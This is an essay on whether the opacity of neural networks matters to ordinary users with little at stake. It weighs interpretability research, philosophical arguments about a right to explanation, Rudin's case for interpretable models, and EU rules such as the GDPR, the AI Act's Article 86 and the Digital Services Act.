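# Does the opacity of neural networks matter to ordinary users with little at stake?

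## What it means for a neural network to be opaque, and to whom

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it acquired in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is opaque to anyone who does not know why it produced a given output. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives a small example. Someone asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the chatbot correctly answers 8. The person who asked does not know how the program reached that answer, and a few years ago the people who built such programs could not have told them much about it.

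People disagree about whether the opacity of neural networks matters to users with little at stake. Some hold that it matters mainly where an output has legal or safety consequences, as in a loan decision or a diagnosis, and that someone who wants a film suggestion, a translation or a quick answer loses nothing by it. Others reply that these systems fail in ways ordinary users cannot see or check, so the failures harm them without their noticing. The disagreement depends largely on what each side means by "opaque", because people use the word for several different conditions.

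### From the weights to the answer

A chatbot's network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple, fixed nonlinear function to update the list. Some layers also mix in numbers from earlier tokens, which is how the network connects "legs" with "webs". After the last layer, the program multiplies the final list by one more table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, describes the running list of numbers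 as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right token would have scored a little higher. Developers choose the kind of network, the learning algorithm and the training material. As Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not typically choose the final values of the weights, and in that sense they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem.

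Having all of a neural network's weights doesn't make it understandable. A toy film recommender might compute a single score, which is twice the share of comedies among the films a viewer has finished, minus the length of the new film in hours. For a viewer at 0.9 and a comedy of an hour and a half, the score is 2 × 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.3. Anyone can see that the film's length lowered its score. But suppose that score and several hundred others feed into a second layer and then a third, and training determines what each of them measures. Every multiplication is still visible, but the quantities no longer have names like "length" or "share of comedies".

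Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, identifies two difficulties. There are too many operations to survey, and they are "sub-symbolic", so no single calculation has an obvious meaning. GPT-2 XL, an early language model that is tiny by present standards, already had 307,200 neurons (small units that each take a weighted sum and pass on a result). Even a list of what each weight does might not be the best explanation of a network's behaviour. Zednik notes that many networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual weights, and that these representations probably explain more of the behaviour than the weights do.

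A person with the complete file of weights can rerun every step behind that 8. This gives them a record of the computation, but not an explanation of what led the system to this output, or to its outputs in general. The physicist Steven Weinberg made the same point about water. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass, he wrote, the result would be a mountain of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would find the turbulence or the temperature in it. People often call neural networks "black boxes", which strictly means systems known only by their inputs and outputs. The term fits the user's position well enough but fits the developers' rather badly, since they can inspect the network's internals whenever they like but have trouble understanding them.

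### Opaque to whom

Weinberg's remark appears in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which is also the source of the standard definition of opacity. Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind. He defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a given time unless X knows, at that time, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys leaves "epistemically relevant" undefined, but Zednik counts an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain some other step or the output.

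On this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a person and a time, so one that baffled everyone in 2023 might baffle fewer people in 2026. Taken literally, though, the word "all" in the definition makes nearly every machine opaque to nearly everyone. Humphreys partly avoids this by letting relevance vary with the agent (one mathematician needs a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to count), but a narrower definition is more useful for a person using a chatbot. For that person, opacity means not knowing why the system produced this output and not another.

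Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to understand it, or the learned model's scale and form may prevent even a trained person with full access from understanding it. Publishing the model removes much of the secrecy, education helps with the lack of training, and only research helps with the third. All three usually apply to someone who uses a commercial chatbot. Many companies do publish their models' weights, but this changes nothing for ordinary users of those models.

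*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) builds on Burrell and distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so a specialist's review can be out of date before it is finished. Their "in principle" category seems too broad, because it includes cases where nobody knows the underlying mathematics yet. Research could close that gap, whereas Humphreys's essential opacity is opacity that a given agent could not remove with any amount of work.

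Zednik adds that opacity depends on a person's role, so the same system can be transparent enough for one person and opaque to another. His example is a bank's loan-scoring system, and he takes the list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues. The teller who types in an applicant's data needs to know what kind of value goes into the income field and which output to pass on. The applicant, the regulator, the engineers and the back-office employee who decides on the loan all need to know other things. Only the engineers need to know what happens between input and output in enough detail to change it.

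In the bank, different people hold those roles. At home, the person who asks the chatbot a question usually also decides what to do with the answer and lives with the result. The model's weights would be the wrong kind of explanation for this person, who would only need to be told something like "It took *bank* to mean a riverbank."

Opacity to the user means that the person using a system does not know why it gave its output, whether or not anyone else does. Opacity to experts means that not even the developers or outside specialists can explain the output or work out where the system will fail.

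### A spreadsheet and a chatbot

A user might add up a year of household spending in a spreadsheet and then ask a chatbot how to cut it, without understanding how either program works. The two programs are about equally opaque to this user. If the user's ignorance were the whole problem with neural networks, it would be just as much of a problem with spreadsheets, and hardly anyone worries about those.

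The difference is in what other people can understand. Suppose the spreadsheet's total is too low because one cell stores its number as text, which the sum function skips. A programmer who reads the code can explain the error and predict which other sheets will have it (every one with a number stored as text in the range). The programmer can also add a warning and be fairly confident that it will appear in all of those sheets and no others. The user benefits without ever learning that there was a problem.

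Suppose the chatbot proposes cancelling a subscription that the user never mentioned. The developers can collect similar cases, train the network further and test whether the error has become rarer, which it often has. But they mostly cannot tell from the weights which other questions will trigger the same error, or whether the extra training has moved it elsewhere. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down in the middle of the highway. He argues that such mistakes generally come to light through extensive testing, because nobody understands the systems well enough to foresee them.

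Opacity could therefore affect an ordinary user directly or indirectly. It affects them directly when they don't learn why the network produced its output, and might have used that output differently, or not at all, had they known. It affects them indirectly when the developers don't understand the network either, and so may fail to foresee a fault or repair it properly. Users of the spreadsheet also don't know how it produces its output, but its developers mostly do. The argument that users don't care how a network works answers only the worry about direct effects, since a passenger with no interest in aircraft engines still benefits from somebody understanding them.

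The contrast is a matter of degree. Ordinary software also ships with bugs that nobody foresaw, and people don't always read the programs they could understand.

### What opacity is not

People often complain that a system is opaque when they are actually bothered that it is wrong, erratic, or impossible to check. Opacity and these other problems tend to occur together, but each can occur without the others.

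A neural network that reads handwritten digits can be opaque without having other problems. There may be nobody who can explain how it tells a 1 from a 7, but it is almost always right, anyone can predict how it will read a clear 7, and anyone can check its answer by looking at the paper.

A system is unreliable for a given kind of question, under given conditions, if too small a share of its outputs is correct. The rule "tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's" is unreliable in many climates, but it is transparent. Anyone can understand why it gives a particular forecast, predict that forecast, and check it the next day.

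A music player that shuffles an album is an example of unpredictability on its own. The order depends on the exact microsecond at which the listener pressed the button, so neither the listener nor the programmer can predict the next song, though the programmer could reconstruct the order afterwards from the recorded time. The player works every time, and the listener can confirm that each song played once.

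An output is checkable if the user can establish that it is correct without relying on the system that gave it. A hiker alone in a mountain hut with one thermometer cannot do that. The hiker knows that the liquid in the tube shrinks in the cold, expects the reading to drop overnight and has good reason to trust thermometers of that make. There is just no second instrument. (What checking costs a chatbot's user, and when anyone bothers, is a large subject of its own.)

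Opacity does make some of the other problems more likely. Wood and Rebera argue that users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes could occur, or why, and so cannot set sensible limits on where to use it. But their own example also shows that a user can catch an error without knowing what caused it. A system for spotting threats flags an unarmed man, and a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing further.

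An opaque system can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its opacity. A failure *due to opacity* is one that someone would have foreseen, caught or repaired sooner had anyone understood the network. A chatbot that gives last year's opening hours because its training text is a year old does not qualify, because the cause is well understood. A fault that the company understood but left alone because a repair cost too much does not qualify either. The moon case is a better candidate, but if a few more nights of test driving would have shown the problem, one can blame thin testing as easily as opacity, and probably both played a part.

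### What researchers could explain by late 2026

Opacity to experts comes in degrees, and it has been shrinking. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that works on it, tries to find the computations inside a network that cause its outputs. One of its successes is explaining how a network answers the question about the animal that spins webs.

Gurnee and colleagues read the network's intermediate states with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change in *h*, the list of numbers at some layer, shifts *h*-final, the list after the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these sensitivities over a thousand prompts to get one matrix *J* for each layer. To read a state, they multiply *h* by *J*, rescale the result, and multiply that by the model's usual output table, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens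 show roughly which words this state tends to make the model produce, now or later, across contexts.

Halfway through the spider question, "spider" appears in the ranking, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. This alone could be a side effect, so the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with an "ant" pattern, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also swapped the patterns for "France" and "China", and the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency all changed accordingly. This is the right kind of explanation because it accounts for why the model gave 8 and not 6. The researchers work for Anthropic, which built the model, but Anthropic also published an invited commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, with an independent replication of some of the findings on another model.

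The patterns the lens picks out make up less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed them, multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but the model still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. In another test, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside a model that was reading a Spanish text. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still continued the text in Spanish when asked to. The network may therefore produce much of what ordinary users want, such as fluent prose or a simple fact, through processes the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues write that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will involve these patterns, and that some of the lens's readings make no sense to them.

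Other methods have similar gaps. A 2025 technique by Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, builds a simpler stand-in for the network and draws a graph of what influenced what. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) reports that the technique gave interpretable graphs for only about 35% of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most detailed analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds only partial explanations, limited to the simpler processes.

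In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that this whole picture was too pessimistic. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda calls the work interesting but "not a significant update", and objects that Cammarata is too loose in counting neurons as having a single meaning. The technical paper had not yet appeared at that point. Even if the 70% figure holds up, it covers only what neurons respond to individually, so it would not resolve Nanda's other worry, that they may do something quite different in combination.

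The indirect route depends on whether any of this lets developers foresee and repair failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, regards the obstacles as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, but it also finds a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and reliably controlling a model. Researchers often cannot tell whether the computation they found is the only one behind a behaviour, and an intervention that works on one model may not work on another. Anthropic's researchers can now say a good deal about why their model answered 8, but they cannot predict from this which animals it will get wrong.

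## The argument that opacity matters only when the stakes are high

Suppose the chatbot does get an animal wrong and tells someone that crabs have eight legs. The person repeats this at dinner, somebody points out that crabs have ten, and nothing further happens. Many people think everyday use is mostly like this, and that ordinary users therefore have no reason to mind that neural networks are opaque. Their argument has four premises:

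1. Developers owe people an explanation of an output, or should bear the cost of one, only where a wrong output can do serious harm or violate someone's rights.
2. Everyday uses, such as choosing a film or translating a menu, can rarely do either.
3. Where the possible harm is small, people notice poor performance as they use a system, and they can switch to another.
4. Demanding explanations costs accuracy, money or users' attention.

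The conclusion is that opacity need not concern ordinary users with little at stake. ("Stakes" means how much someone loses if an output is wrong and they act on it.)

Hamilton Mann makes nearly the whole argument in an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He writes that the average user of a streaming service or a phone's autocorrect cares whether it works and has little use for the details, much as most drivers are content not to understand their engines. He adds that explanations might even overwhelm users with information they find redundant or confusing. Mann also thinks models people can understand tend to perform worse, though he gives no measurements. The academic versions of the argument are more careful, and they differ on what makes an explanation unnecessary.

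### Where explanations seem unnecessary

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, name two conditions, either of which is enough. One is that unacceptable results have no significant consequences. The other is that people have studied the problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it is imperfect. Their examples are advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The last of these can only qualify under the second condition, since a wrong output could kill everyone on board. Even in this early source, then, low stakes are only one of two excuses, and a good record is the other. (Whether a good record really can replace an explanation is a separate question.)

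The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of the best-known critics of black boxes in courts and hospitals, limits her criticism to high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) wants organisations to replace black boxes used for such decisions with models that people can follow, but she does not ask this of film recommenders. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, explain the difference historically. Machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting, labelling pictures on the internet and placing advertisements, where a system can make mistakes regularly without doing irreparable harm. In a bail or loan decision, a single mistake may do such harm.

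This concession is narrower than it looks. Rudin wants models that people can understand mainly for high-stakes decisions and for troubleshooting, which engineers have to do whatever the stakes are. For example, an understandable model would help a team find out why its recommender keeps offering horror films to children.

The philosopher Scott Robbins gives the most detailed defence of premise 1 in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). He objects to the principle, common in companies' and governments' ethics guidelines, that AI should be "explicable". He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the particular act and the harm it can do, not on who or what performs it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. Nobody would conclude from this that children in general must be explicable.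 Similarly, he argues, a loan refusal needs an explanation whether a clerk or a neural network produced it, while a move in the board game Go doesn't need one from either. The program AlphaGo wronged nobody when it beat the champion Ke Jie without explaining any of its moves.

His other cases are less clear-cut. When a bank's software flags a card payment as fraudulent, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. False alarms are annoying, but Robbins sees no reason to ask for explanations, because the customer makes the final decision and all that matters is how well the software does compared with other methods. He also discusses a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Citing a 2018 press article, he reports that it was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster.

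The stakes in an emergency call are high, but Robbins argues that the program cannot make things worse, since an operator without it would have missed the same cardiac arrest. However, a footnote in his paper raises the problem that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program flags one, and then miss cases they would once have caught. Similarly, a chatbot's answer is a harmless extra only if the user would not otherwise have known better or looked further.

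Robbins concedes that it would be "incredibly difficult" to establish that a given system carries no risk of harm, and that developers would need to meet some standard of risk before claiming it. He thinks his argument needs only some uses that clearly carry little risk. *AI and explainability, a non-problem?*, a blog post from the Norwegian university OsloMet, accepts his argument and adds the example of translating a web page, where readers need a good translation but not an explanation of each word. It also acknowledges that a trivial decision may have later consequences for which someone has to answer, and that people may disagree about whether a decision needs an explanation.

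Robbins's second argument is what he calls a catch-22. An explanation of a loan refusal, he says, is useful only to someone who knows which reasons are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write those reasons into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, calls the low-risk part of Robbins's case uncontroversial but rejects the catch-22, because people can tell whether someone has recognised a cat for the right reasons, or is driving sensibly, without being able to write down rules for either. This objection seems right, and it means that explanations can still be useful in high-stakes cases, but it doesn't affect the exemption for low-stakes ones.

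### Explanations for trivial decisions

Premise 1 combines a claim about when an explanation is worth reading with a claim about when somebody owes one. The first claim is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *q* the chance that an explanation would lead the user to catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on it, and *c* the effort of reading the explanation, measured in the same units as *L*. The explanation is worth reading if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*.

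Suppose one film suggestion in ten is bad, a bad one wastes twenty minutes, and a short line such as "because you watched three films by this director" would expose one in ten of the bad suggestions. The line then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 minutes, or 12 seconds, per suggestion. It is worth reading if that takes three seconds but not if it takes fifteen. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how large *q* is for real explanations. But the example shows that even when little is at stake, an explanation can be worth reading if it is quick enough to read.

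Robbins could accept this, because he distinguishes between an explanation that would be useful and one that is morally required. Still, one of his examples shows that an explanation can be useful even when nothing is at stake. A chess player picks a move because it makes the board look nicely balanced, and it happens to be the best move. Nobody who knew the reason would take that player's advice on the next move. Similarly, if a chatbot names the right film for a bad reason, the user has lost nothing so far, but knowing the reason would have helped them judge how much to trust the next suggestion.

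The claim about what people are owed is harder to assess, partly because, as Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency*, researchers have written much more about what explanations are than about why anyone should have a right to them. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) bases such a right on "informed self-advocacy", roughly a person's ability to put their interests to those who make decisions about them and to adapt to the rules those people apply. A job applicant rejected by a program can't contest the rejection, or do better next time, without some idea of what counted against them.

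This is a real objection to premise 1, because that premise mentions only wrong outputs. Even if the program was right to reject the applicant, the applicant still has an interest in knowing why. Other philosophers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe a certain kind of consideration to the people they make decisions about, in what they believe as well as in what they do, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates this duty. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, treats opaque decision-making as a threat to people's autonomy that should be weighed against the drawbacks of transparency.

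These arguments mostly don't apply to a film suggestion. Vredenburgh defends self-advocacy as something that matters in "hierarchical, non-voluntary institutions", and a streaming service is neither hierarchical in her sense nor compulsory. Nobody imposes a decision on the viewer, who can ignore the suggestion or cancel the subscription. The same is true of someone who asks a chatbot to translate a menu. But these cases are exempt because nobody has power over the user, not because the user has little to lose.

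The difference matters for small decisions by powerful institutions. Suppose a bank's fraud software locks a traveller's card each time she buys a train ticket abroad, and each lock delays her by ten minutes. On Robbins's view, she has no claim to an explanation. On a self-advocacy view, she might have one, because if she knew that foreign ticket machines trigger the lock, she could warn the bank before her next trip. She can change banks, but she can hardly do without one. The case is borderline, and people face quite a few like it in a week, such as a suspended account or a parcel firm's automatic refusal of a claim for a broken mug.

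Not everyone accepts that people have such a right even in serious cases. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, a philosophical article, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and that it is better to judge the systems by their outcomes. If these critics are right, premise 1 gives explanations too much weight, and ordinary users have even less of a claim to them.

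Premise 1 therefore needs an amendment, but the amendment changes little for ordinary users. A person may be owed an explanation when an output can do serious harm or violate a right, and also when an institution with power over that person uses the output to decide about them. Buijsman's 2026 paper on explainability fits this fairly well. It argues that what ultimately matters is being able to explain *decisions*, which is possible even when an opaque system plays a supporting role. At home the user decides, and can explain watching a film by saying that the chatbot suggested it and they liked the trailer.

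### A problem that nobody has fully specified

Doshi-Velez and Kim are an odd source for a defense of opacity in everyday chatbots, because their main argument counts against it. They hold that the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness*, which arises when the developers' statement of the problem leaves out something people care about, so that no test against that statement will reveal whether the system gets it right. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be calculated, as when engineers work out how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is.

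Doshi-Velez and Kim give five kinds of case:

- A scientist wants knowledge from a model, and nobody can state completely what knowledge is.
- A system does a task so complex that its developers cannot list all the ways it might fail.
- People want a fair system, but their idea of fairness is too abstract to write into it.
- A system pursues a stand-in for the real goal, like a clinical program that aims to lower cholesterol and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.
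- Two goals compete, such as privacy and accurate prediction, and nobody fully understands how much of one costs how much of the other.

In each case, an explanation is one way to make the effects of the gap visible.

Postcode sorting has hardly any such gap. Each reading is either right or wrong, and the post office can count the errors. A general-purpose chatbot is near the other extreme. Its developers cannot list the questions people will ask, let alone the ways the answers could go wrong. They train it to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly, but these are proxies for true and useful answers. They also want it to be both helpful and cautious, which are competing goals. By the incompleteness criterion, a chatbot needs explaining more than almost any example in the paper.

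Yet by the first of the two conditions, someone who asks a chatbot for a film recommendation needs no explanation, because a bad film has no significant consequences. This tension hardly arose in 2017, when most systems did one job. Anyone who knows that a system sorts postcodes also knows what is at stake. A chatbot may suggest a comedy and then use the same weights to answer a question about mixing painkillers, so the stakes depend on the request.

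The best way to reconcile the two is probably to apply the condition to each use and the criterion to the whole system. The person choosing a film can do without an explanation. The developers can less easily claim the exemption, because they don't know what users will ask next and can't say that unacceptable answers in general have no significant consequences. They also can't easily claim that the problem is well studied, because people use the system for many different problems.

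Developers could test medical questions with special care and leave film suggestions alone, as long as the network's behaviour on one topic is separate from its behaviour on the other. But extra training may only move an error elsewhere, so developers would need some understanding of the network to know how separate the topics are. This supports making networks less opaque to experts, though it gives users no reason to want an explanation of every film suggestion.

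### Does understanding cost accuracy?

Rudin attacks premise 4. She calls it a "myth" that more interpretable models must be less accurate. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted so that people can follow how it reaches a prediction. She contrasts this with keeping a black box and building a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model cannot match the black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong.

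One of her examples is an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of if-then rules. It looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule earns its place only by cutting the error by at least one percentage point. For predicting whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years, the algorithm found a list of three rules that used only age, sex and number of earlier offences. It did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts that draws on more than 130 factors.

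That comparison shows that three public rules can match a secret questionnaire, but it provides little evidence about neural networks, so it is a weaker objection to premise 4 than it seems. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it.

Rudin's other examples are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Her team entered a transparent model instead and won a prize. She reports that the interpretable and black-box approaches performed equally well. In an earlier project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to understand the models improved accuracy more, because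 it exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, some of its members are probably close to a simple function, and that function will be nearly as accurate as the best model. An accurate interpretable model therefore often exists, even if it is hard to find. She presents this as a theory that would explain her experience, and it depends heavily on the assumption that a large, varied set probably includes models close to a simple function.

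Rudin's claim may not apply to chatbots. It is strongest for what she calls structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and debts. Rudin and Carlson say that neural networks may be the better choice for raw data such as pixels or sound recordings, and they mention the networks' record-breaking results on language tasks. Text seems much more like raw data than like a table, because a word such as "bank" is of very little use to a model until it has interpreted the surrounding words.

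For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles one stored sparrow's head and its throat another's. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on, so raw data don't rule out interpretability. But this network only has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a chatbot has to write open-ended replies to almost anything, and neither of Rudin's papers describes an interpretable system that does so. Three rules were enough to predict arrests, but if a list of rules could write decent English, it might be too long for anyone to read, and therefore opaque as well.

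Buijsman's reply to Robbins also applies to conversation. If people can recognise a cat but cannot write down the rules for doing so, they probably cannot write down the rules for conversation either. Rudin's evidence therefore doesn't support extending her denial to language models, though the lack of an example doesn't prove that nobody could build a readable language model that works as well. For now, anyone who insisted on a chatbot that was readable by design would probably have to accept a worse one.

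A more modest demand, however, is that developers study the networks they already have. Reading a finished model's internal states, as in the spider example, doesn't make the model less accurate, but it does cost money. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models take considerable computing and expertise to build, but argues that for high-stakes decisions this costs less than a flawed model. For film suggestions, the same reasoning seems to favour leaving the network opaque.

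But developers pay for understanding a network once per model, while any benefit is spread over everyone who uses it. Suppose a company spent 20 million dollars a year on such research for a chatbot with 100 million users. That is 20 cents per user per year, and a user might easily lose more than 20 cents' worth of time to errors that the research could have prevented. It is uncertain whether the research would prevent them, since developers can't yet do much with what they find. Still, the low stakes of each use don't by themselves show that the research costs too much.

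Making networks less opaque takes users' attention only if they have to read something. A "why this?" button takes almost no attention from people who never press it, and research inside the company takes none. Premise 4 is therefore a good reason not to insist on readable chatbots or compulsory explanations, but it gives developers little reason to stop trying to understand their networks.

### An air-quality forecast

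Premises 2 and 3 depend on the stakes of everyday use and on what users can check. Both premises can quickly become doubtful, as one of Rudin's examples shows. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a private company's machine-learning model. The model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerously bad.

Checking the air quality before a run is ordinary, and on most days a wrong answer would do no harm. During the fires, a wrong answer to the same question could have put someone in hospital. Some people could notice the error because they found ash on their cars. A runner whose car was in a garage could have noticed it only by comparing the rating with another source, and would have needed a reason to do that.

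## What counts as high or low stakes

As the air-quality forecast shows, the same everyday question can be harmless one day and dangerous another. This makes it harder than it looks to assess premise 2 of the argument, that everyday uses can rarely do serious harm or violate anyone's rights.

People also mean different things by "low stakes". They may mean that the law doesn't treat a decision as serious, that one wrong output would do little harm to one person, or that all the wrong outputs together do little harm. A use can be low-stakes in one of these senses and high-stakes in another.

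### What European law treats as serious

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, contains one of the best-known legal tests. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The law's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people who face such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

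The sum of money at issue can be small. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused to give a customer, CK, the contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had automatically rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the company claimed that its method was a trade secret and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received contradicted this rating by showing that her credit standing was very good.

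The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. A complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions a better option, which is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That comes close to explaining why the system produced this output and not another. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or a supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

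The size of the loss can't be what made CK's case serious, because the contract she was refused cost €10 a month, roughly the price of a film subscription. Her case differs from that of someone choosing a film because a company made a decision about her. This fits the amendment to premise 1, which added decisions by institutions that have power over a person. But the judgment doesn't establish that every refusal of a €10 contract is "significant", because the Court was asked what an explanation must contain, not how much a person must lose before they can demand one.

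### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act instead lists areas in which AI systems count as high-risk. National Law Review notes that these include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

The Act has its own right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based on the output of a listed system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

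This is an explanation of the decision, and it may leave the network as opaque as before. An employer might say that its software ranked an applicant 80th out of 90, that a manager read only the top 20 applications, and that the software gave the most weight to work experience. Nobody would need to know why the network ranked this applicant 80th and not 15th to give this explanation.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, this means the GDPR right comes first. Article 86 would then probably apply mainly to decisions in which a human took part, since the GDPR right covers only solely automated ones.

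It is also unclear when people can start to use it. The Act began to apply in general on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, did not change that date, as Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records. But it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

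Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list among the postponed parts, so on paper people have had the right since August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

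The Omnibus also shows how hard it is to separate convenience from danger in advance by looking only at a system's purpose. Under one new paragraph, a system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as user assistance or convenience, is not a safety component of a product. The next paragraph makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. On this wording, an oven's recipe assistant would not be a safety component unless a fault in it could leave the gas on.

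For the listed areas, purpose matters more. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines rely on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider states in its instructions and technical documentation. This works well for a program sold for screening job applicants, but less well for a general chatbot, whose users may ask for a limerick and then for advice about a child's fever. The parent who asks about the fever has no claim under Article 86, because no organisation has made a decision about them.

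BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wants a broader right. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it says that obscure algorithms now make decisions even in "basic online interactions" and that consumers should always have a right to an explanation when AI-driven decisions affect them individually. Even this right would not obviously cover a wrong answer from a chatbot, which isn't a decision about the user.

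### A duty to explain holiday videos

Another European law requires explanations regardless of the stakes. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, applies to any platform that uses a recommender system, whether it recommends holiday videos or election news. The platform's terms and conditions must set out the system's main parameters, including which criteria matter most in choosing what users see, and why. They must also describe any options users have to change those parameters.

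The law exempts small companies. It also defines platforms as services that spread material their users supply, so a streaming service that shows only films it has licensed falls outside the definition. Platforms that are covered have to explain their outputs only in general terms. A platform might say that it gives the most weight to what people watched recently, which would not tell a viewer why it recommended a particular video.

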